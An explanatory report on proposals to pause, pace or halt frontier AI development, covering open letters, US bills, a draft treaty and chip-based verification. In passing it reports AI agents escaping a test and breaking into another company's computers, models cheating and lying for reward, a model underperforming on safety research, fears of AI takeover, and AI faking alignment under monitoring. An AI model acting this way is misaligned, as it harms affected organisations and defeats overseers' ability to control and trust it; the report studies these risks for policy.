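# Shutting down or pausing AI: why it is politically hard, and what past restraint of technology suggests

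## What it means to stop AI

Proposals to stop artificial intelligence range from switching off a single program to permanently banning the development of more capable ones worldwide. Supporters fear that AI companies will soon build systems that nobody can control. Opponents think a stop would forfeit large benefits or hand the technology to a rival. The argument reached the general public in March 2023, when thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. It resumed much more intensely in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test at the American company OpenAI and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. By early December 2026, two bills for a pause were in committee in the US Congress, the American and Chinese governments were refusing to slow down, and the heads of several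 AI companies were asking for slower progress, though not for a stop.

Part of the difficulty is that "stop" covers acts with very different consequences. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2023, heard a lot of talk that spring about pulling the plug. She replied, "I'm not sure there is a single plug" (Meyer, 2023, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*).

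### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the output, and repeats this for months. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Inference is the computation that happens after training, when the numbers stay fixed and the model produces an answer to each user request.

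Compute means the chips and the computing work that both activities use. Engineers count the work in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Lawmakers like this measure because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. One of the bills before Congress sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a cautious round figure for a data-centre chip, would take about 300 years to reach that total, while a hundred thousand of them working together without losing any speed would take a little over a day. Such a threshold therefore covers many more training runs than the few largest.

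If only training stops, ChatGPT keeps working, and users notice only that no stronger model arrives. If inference stops, the service disappears, along with whatever hospitals, banks or programmers have built on it. A training pause is therefore much less disruptive for users, but it doesn't help against a model that is already dangerous. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were running on a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so a freeze on new training or releases would not have switched them off.

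Training and inference are harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. Developers continue to train a model after its release, in short extra rounds known as fine-tuning, partly to fix faults. According to The Standard, the House bill would forbid companies to modify or fine-tune the systems it covers during the pause. Under a strict reading, companies could keep running those models but could not fix them by retraining. A model running inference can also write code and do research for its successor, so new ideas could continue to accumulate during a training pause.

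### Sorting the possible stops

In this report, a shutdown means switching off a running AI system or withdrawing access to it. A pause temporarily stops the training or release of more capable systems but usually leaves existing ones in use. A ban is a stop meant to be permanent. "Halt" means any full stop to frontier development (work on the most capable general-purpose models of the day), whether a pause or a ban.

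Pacing means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized the word in September 2026, and The Indian Express quotes him as insisting that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The difference between pacing and pausing can be small, however. Amodei imagines a series of checkpoints that a model passes only with the right safety certificate, and a developer that cannot obtain the certificate has temporarily paused.

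Many proposals single out superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in most or all cognitive fields. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large technological risks, calls for a prohibition on developing it. The term has since become ambiguous. *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that President Trump decided AI had a branding problem and renamed the whole technology "Super Intelligence". A ban on superintelligence in the older sense would not affect most present-day AI.

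Proposals to stop AI can differ in what stops, who orders the stop, how many take part and what ends it. The table sorts examples by what stops.

| What stops | Example | Who orders it | Who takes part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A running model | The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026 that Broadband Breakfast describes | Department of Homeland Security | The operator of the system in question |
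| Access to a model | Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 | The national data-protection authority | One company, in one country |
| Release of new models | OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | One company |
| Training | OpenAI's pause of a little over two weeks in 2026, which The Indian Express reported | The company | One company |
| Production of chips | A ten-year "hardwired" pause, which its designers explained to Nautilus | The US and China, by agreement | Both powers, and ideally other states |
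| Research and development | The prohibition in the 2025 statement of the Future of Life Institute | Governments, by implication | Every developer |

The measures in the lower rows act earlier in the process and take longer to have an effect. Under the hardwired pause, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Chips already in data centres would still work, so the plan also needs inspectors who can find them and check that nobody is training on them.

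Pauses differ in who orders them. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and it bears the commercial cost alone. A regulator or legislature can also bind competitors, but only within its own territory. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, raised a problem that recurs throughout the debate when he spoke at a San Francisco protest in November 2026. He said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does, according to Zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek report on the rally.

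How a pause would end gets less attention than it deserves. Some pauses have a fixed length, like the six months proposed in 2023 or the ten years in the chip plan, and would end whether or not anyone had solved the problem. Others last until a condition is met. The pause in the House bill would end once a new federal department had its full staff and had issued the required safety rules, steps that a hostile administration could delay for years or rush through in months. The 2025 statement sets a harder condition, requiring both a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its prohibition is formally conditional but would work as a ban if the consensus never came.

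### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

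The request was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay in use. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed, as did a few researchers at Google's laboratory, DeepMind. Pranksters added false names in the first days, but the letter still had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and passed 30,000 within a year. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign. Amodei later explained that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world, so there was little to learn from stopping to study them.

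Critics objected to the letter on several grounds. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's answer was to use training compute as a proxy for power and set a threshold on it, an approach the 2026 bills took up. Mitchell and three co-authors, whose paper on the dangers of language models was cited in the letter's first footnote, had a more fundamental objection. In a reply published by the research institute DAIR (2023), they accused the signatories of feeding hype about imaginary digital minds while ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power that were already under way.

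Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed the pause because they thought the technology too valuable to delay. "I'm all for regulating products that get in the hands of people," LeCun said in VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*, but he saw no purpose in regulating research, because more research would make systems better and safer. Ng argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that letting them pause technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. Investors and lobbyists cited China in their objections, as Meyer noted in his round-up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the risk of extinction from AI, thought the letter far too weak and wanted a stop with no end date.

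When asked about China, the institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That is probably right, but the institute also admitted in the same FAQ that six months was too short to finish the governance work the pause was meant to make room for. It hoped the pause would get that work started.

No laboratory paused in response. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that was already its schedule. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute (2023) issued a press release in which Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, complained that the companies admitted the risks but would not say when or how they might slow down. Six months later, Aguirre (2024) judged in *The Pause Letter* that they had if anything sped up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was more cheerful. He told Albergotti (2023),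 in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to let people voice their worry without being dismissed as Luddites.

The failure is good evidence that an open letter cannot stop AI companies, but it has little bearing on whether a law could. The signatories had asked fierce competitors to hold back and trust their rivals to do the same, without inspections or penalties, and no government acted on the letter's fallback proposal.

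### From the letter to the bills of 2026

The letter's most direct successor was a protest movement called PauseAI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur who headed a software firm, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job on hold to run it. The group wants to pause training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. It also wants an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. Its members first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later held demonstrations in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. The crowds have stayed small. A London march in February 2026 drew a little over 300 people, and one by the British branch that November drew hundreds, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

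The 2025 statement on superintelligence passed 50,000 signatures early on, including those of five Nobel laureates, and had more than 71,000 by late July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, with religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. The statement asked for a halt to superintelligence alone, with no fixed term, whereas the 2023 open letter had asked for a six-month pause on anything stronger than GPT-4.

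In the autumn of 2026, people with some power to act began to call for AI to be slowed or stopped. Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Eleven days later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Pacing was not enough for Sanders. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* quotes him as saying that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas ..." A British member of parliament, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill against superintelligence the same month. Protesters rallied outside OpenAI in October for a freeze and again in November for a treaty between the US and China. The day after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded that they put a pause at the top of their agenda.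 The new majority takes over in January 2027 and faces a president who has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported. The companies have so far signed only a voluntary accord.

Those who want a halt would stop frontier development, either permanently or until there is strong reason to think more capable systems are safe. Those who want to slow down would let development continue only as fast as safety work and outside checks can keep up with it. Those who want to press on would keep building at full speed and deal with the risks along the way.

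## The case for a halt

Most people who want frontier development to stop share an argument with four claims:

1. Continued development carries a serious risk of catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.
2. Methods for making such systems safe will not be ready in time.
3. Governments can stop the work now, because it depends on hardware that they can find and count.
4. Stopping gets harder the longer they wait.

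The fullest version of the case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) begin with the point that engineers cannot read an AI system's goals from the numbers set during training, or edit those numbers to change its goals. If such a system became far more capable than people, it might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

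Advocates of a halt cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences to show that this worry is common among experts. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25%. These are informed guesses that can't be checked against past cases, but the argument doesn't depend on precise estimates. Societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as Scher and colleagues point out, so an estimate ten times too high would still leave a risk worth acting on.

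In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano gives a bleaker figure. Christiano co-invented one of the training techniques behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His personal view is that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50%.

Christiano is also pessimistic about safety methods. Training rewards models for high scores, and they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. Scher and colleagues add that developers still cannot stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, which should be far easier than controlling a system smarter than its makers.

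Some companies hope that AI systems will do the safety research themselves. MIRI answers that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may already be untrustworthy. Mowshowitz (2026), in the weekly newsletter *AI #194*, reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which does not support that hope. MIRI therefore wants an agreement to halt that could last decades. Its researchers don't claim to know that the work will take that long, and they want leaders to be able to end the halt early if it finishes sooner.

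Christiano accepts much of this but does not call for a halt. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and oversight to brake hard later. So he disagrees with MIRI mainly about whether a hard stop can wait.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The claim that governments can stop AI rests on their ability to control the supply of chips, much as they control fissile material to limit nuclear weapons. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor most of the world's production by watching a few factories, though they concede that China has a domestic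 supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition. The two countries would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body below it would write the detailed rules.

Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train freely below 10²². A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, because developers have released many of them openly and cannot withdraw them. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

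The ban starts below the scale of models that were near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues want this margin because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason for a low limit. Each new model speeds up work on its successor, so the last steps towards dangerous abilities are the fastest. If the limit were high, a violator would have only those steps left to take, and everyone else would have little time to react.

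Next, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site open to inspection. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. The threshold follows from the training limits. An undeclared cluster just under the threshold, running efficiently, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

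Finding the clusters is harder than defining them. Scher and colleagues say intelligence services can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so linking the chips with slow cables would prevent much of the training. If none of this satisfied the inspectors, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

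Chip monitoring is the least finished part of the plan. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports no known prototype that verifies inference well enough to slow training substantially. Switching off all the chips would work, but it would end the everyday AI services that make a halt bearable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler stopgap, in which the government temporarily requires companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

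The treaty would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chip-making machines. A state that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then whatever other means members chose to disrupt the project. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper, says plainly that those means might include military force in extreme cases.

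The restrictions would end once conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest signs that this point had been reached, such as a safety field with years of demonstrated success. They admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote.

### The hardwired pause

The hardwired pause, proposed by the Berkeley researchers Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, would control the same supply chain as MIRI's plan but change the chips it produces. Their syndicated article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint ran in English, describes inference-only chips that would run approved models quickly but restrict certain operations that training requires. As these chips spread, owners would retire the old training-capable ones, which could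 otherwise be used to restart a race. Until then, the plan needs much of the same monitoring as MIRI's.

In the strictest version, the factory etches the numbers of a single model permanently into the silicon. The Toronto start-up Taalas has already built such a chip, the HC1, around Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user. That would be 74 times the speed of an Nvidia H200, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*, though nobody had published independent tests. The HC1 holds eight billion numbers. At the same density, a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips, so the HC1 does not yet prove that a frontier model would fit this design. A chip tied to one model is also a poor purchase while better models keep arriving. A pause would remove that drawback and so help create a market for the hardware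 that the pause depends on.

The designers accept that nobody may ever catch a person training a small model on one computer. Going well beyond Astra, however, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheat would have to pretend the whole time to be earning money from inference. Fithian told Nautilus that purchases on this scale also leave tax records, because a business that hides $10 million of equipment loses large deductions.

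Eichengreen and his co-authors list several weaknesses in Mint. The pause might fail if governments missed too many of the old chips. Owners of the approved models could become protected monopolists. The length of the pause, a decade or more, depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, which may be the largest uncertainty in the plan.

### The bill in Congress

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) in September 2026. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times MIRI's, and its ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause ended. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which would punish executives personally, unlike a fine on a rich company. Both versions were in committee in early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors plan to reintroduce theirs in January 2027.

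A national law can rely on courts, company records and employees who report violations, so enforcing it at home requires much less new machinery than a treaty. But its reach is limited. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Even supporters of a halt don't expect a US statute to be enough.

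### What delay could make irreversible

Barnett asks how governments that later wanted to restrain AI might find that they no longer could. He lists fifteen developments in four groups.

- Hardware may escape control, because sellers and smugglers scatter chips among too many owners, because production spreads to more factories, or because owners learn to fool the monitors.
- Compute thresholds may stop working, because training becomes more efficient or because developers learn to spread one run over many small clusters.
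- Someone may build or release a dangerous model.
- Politics may turn against restraint, for instance through dependence on AI, company lobbying or a war between the United States and China.

Barnett rates five of the fifteen problems as almost impossible to reverse: better training algorithms, new ways of building AI that need less training compute, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can run and copy itself without human help. All five concern information, and a government cannot erase an algorithm once it is widely known. It can in principle track down chips, though Barnett thinks widespread dispersal would be difficult to undo. He counts company influence and a refusal to accept inspections among the reversible problems.

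Nobody knows how to prove that a dangerous model has been deleted, so a company or country that destroyed every copy would have no way to convince its rivals. A model consists of numbers called weights, and those of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way. Even a tamper-proof log of the whole process might not help, because someone could reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the chips give off. The developer is in the best position to do this and may have the strongest motive.

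A late halt would be much more intrusive than an early one. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a handful of chips can run it. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control inference on small clusters as well as training on large ones. If the model leaked, such control might be impossible.

Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is. For now he recommends that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for monitoring technology, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China. He makes a strong case for preparing to stop, but a government could accept his whole argument and still let training continue.

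The MIRI and Berkeley plans both leave existing models running. That is safe only if none of those models is dangerous in Barnett's broad sense, which includes being able to give substantial help in building a dangerous successor. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two because AI is starting to automate AI research. If he is right, this condition may not hold for long.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also supports the claim about delay, using a mathematical model of a single laboratory. In the model, a pause adds risk because the laboratory keeps holding a system that carries some danger every month. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to the accumulated risk and later reduces it by 0.201. The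 added risk is larger when the system in hand is more dangerous. It equals the later reduction for a pause that begins at 12.8 months, and a pause that begins after that raises the total risk.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The result also assumes that the risk of each advance grows only in proportion to speed. If risk grows faster than that, the burst of progress after a pause could add risk. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), chips that pile up during a halt also shorten the time a secret project would need to reach the frozen frontier. The MIRI draft would let the executive council cap yearly chip production for this reason, and the hardwired pause would stop production of training chips.

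### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute every year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ operations, so it fits under a threshold T once t reaches log(10²⁶ ÷ T) ÷ log r. For the 10²⁵ limit in the bill before Congress, that takes log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years, if the requirement falls threefold each year, and less than seven months if it falls sixtyfold. The table adds the two MIRI limits and, for illustration, a tenfold rate.

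| Threshold | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ (the US bill) | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban) | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²² (MIRI's monitoring) | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

Even at the slowest rate, training a model with this capability would fit under MIRI's ban in a little over four years. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could then train one in two years. The compute needed to match the largest current models would have to fall further. Fithian's estimate for Astra implies roughly 10²⁷ operations if each chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. Training an equally capable model would fit under the bill's limit after about four years at the threefold rate, or thirteen months at the sixtyfold rate.

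The published rates come from a period when companies spent heavily on experiments, so a halt would presumably slow the improvement. But progress can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of normal progress.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the executive council would have to approve the change. Each reduction brings smaller clusters and more owners under control. If efficiency kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

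### Surveillance and the policing of research

At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell inference and build narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026).

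That objection seems exaggerated for inspections at large data centres. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. Few people outside those industries notice. The objection is stronger for smaller clusters. To enforce a limit of 16 H100s, officials would have to search sales records and watch for people who assemble loose chips. To enforce the research ban, they would have to interview specialists about their work and encourage colleagues to report them.

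Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they see a greater danger in continuing to develop AI. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply depends on superintelligence being both near and controllable, and MIRI itself doubts that anyone could control it. The reply is more persuasive to people who expect the safety problem to be solved. To someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, the inspectors look like the more immediate threat to liberty.

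The other objection is that governments cannot police research at all, because a new algorithm needs no factory and can be sent by email. MIRI's researchers answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret programme would have trouble hiding their absence. Inspectors at permitted training runs could also spot methods not on the approved list. These checks might well expose a large organized programme, but they would do little to stop someone from testing a clever idea in a run of under 10²² operations, which the treaty does not restrict. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, that states may not open classified laboratories to inspectors, and that limits on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

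In their article, Eichengreen and his co-authors rely on hardware controls and do not propose a ban on research. They concede that cheating would become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient.

Even imperfectly enforced limits on research could delay AI capabilities considerably. If the limits cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to one-and-a-half-fold, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations would need 5.7 years to fit under the bill's limit instead of 2.1, and more than eleven years to fit under MIRI's. This would require closer supervision of AI researchers, a small profession. With weaker supervision, the capability would fit under the limits sooner, and the state would have to monitor many more people's computers.

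## The case against a halt

Opponents of a halt either want to slow AI development or want to continue it without delay because they expect delay to do more harm than good. The heads of several AI companies favor slowing down, and many of their employees publicly took the same position in the summer of 2026.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. The signers wanted the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A few days later, Willison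 (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The signers wanted the ability to slow down but left open when anyone should use it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces OpenAI's own statement, in which the company expects the need to arise "at some point in the future". But by September, Pachocki was more worried, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

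The companies turned to the government because they face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer a general slowdown to a general race, but each gains by racing whatever its rivals do, so they all race. Reliable checks on rivals, with penalties for cheating, would change those incentives.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, is more sceptical. It finds evidence that AI research is heading towards full automation, but says it is less clear how much this would speed up progress or create severe risks. It still favours some preparation, partly because public anger might otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

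### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) makes the fullest argument for slowing down. He thought progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The Hugging Face breach also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

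Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access who would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Some banks already have regulators embedded in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

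Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for a federal law on 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law would apply to companies at or near the frontier and would:

- require a risk assessment before a company trains a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, and public reports of serious incidents;
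- require testing by a government agency or a licensed outside body, and let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks;
- require companies to admit embedded evaluators;
- impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help improve the next generation;
- set safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and let the authorities block models that fall short.

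The waiting period limits how fast AI can improve itself. If each new model had to wait 90 days before working on its successor, there could be only about four generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26. But older models could keep helping during the wait, and Anthropic's version exempts safety research, which can be hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable.

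Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would accept one that included everyone. MIRI's treaty would include China, so the only arguments left against it would be AI's benefits and Amodei's confidence about safety. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that confidence, or of how Anthropic would find out if it was misplaced.

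Amodei would use extra time to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he thinks another year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. But researchers could do the same work during a pause that left those models running, so this argument supports a pause at least as well as it supports pacing.

His plan didn't satisfy people who want firmer limits. Representative Casar, who co-sponsored the bill for a pause, responded that AI "too powerful for humans to control" should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

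### Plan A, a pause for later

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, takes a position between supporters and opponents of a halt. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the group recommends, not what it predicts. In this "Plan A", the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

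Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two governments first take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and power use. They then move the chips to licensed data centres where each side can inspect the other's work. Companies keep training and selling AI there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate.

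During the pause, AI systems with the abilities of top scientists would work on alignment. Because the planners don't assume these systems are trustworthy, they would run them in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and other AI systems would watch for suspicious behaviour. MIRI's objection still applies, because a system able to solve alignment may also be able to fake a solution.

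*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent halt has two main weaknesses. It would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the AI race in worse political conditions. The longer it lasted, the more time a secret project would have. The summary estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

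That estimate depends on how fast a small secret project could improve its methods. If training efficiency tripled every year, the hidden 1.5% could do the work of the whole original stock in under four years. A project with few chips for experiments would presumably improve more slowly, but how much more slowly is uncertain.

Plan A would also slow AI much less than the word "pause" suggests. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Under the plan, the economy grows at double-digit and even triple-digit annual rates, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

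### What a delay would cost

People who oppose a halt begin with the good that AI could do, and Amodei makes much of this case himself. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a short delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented.

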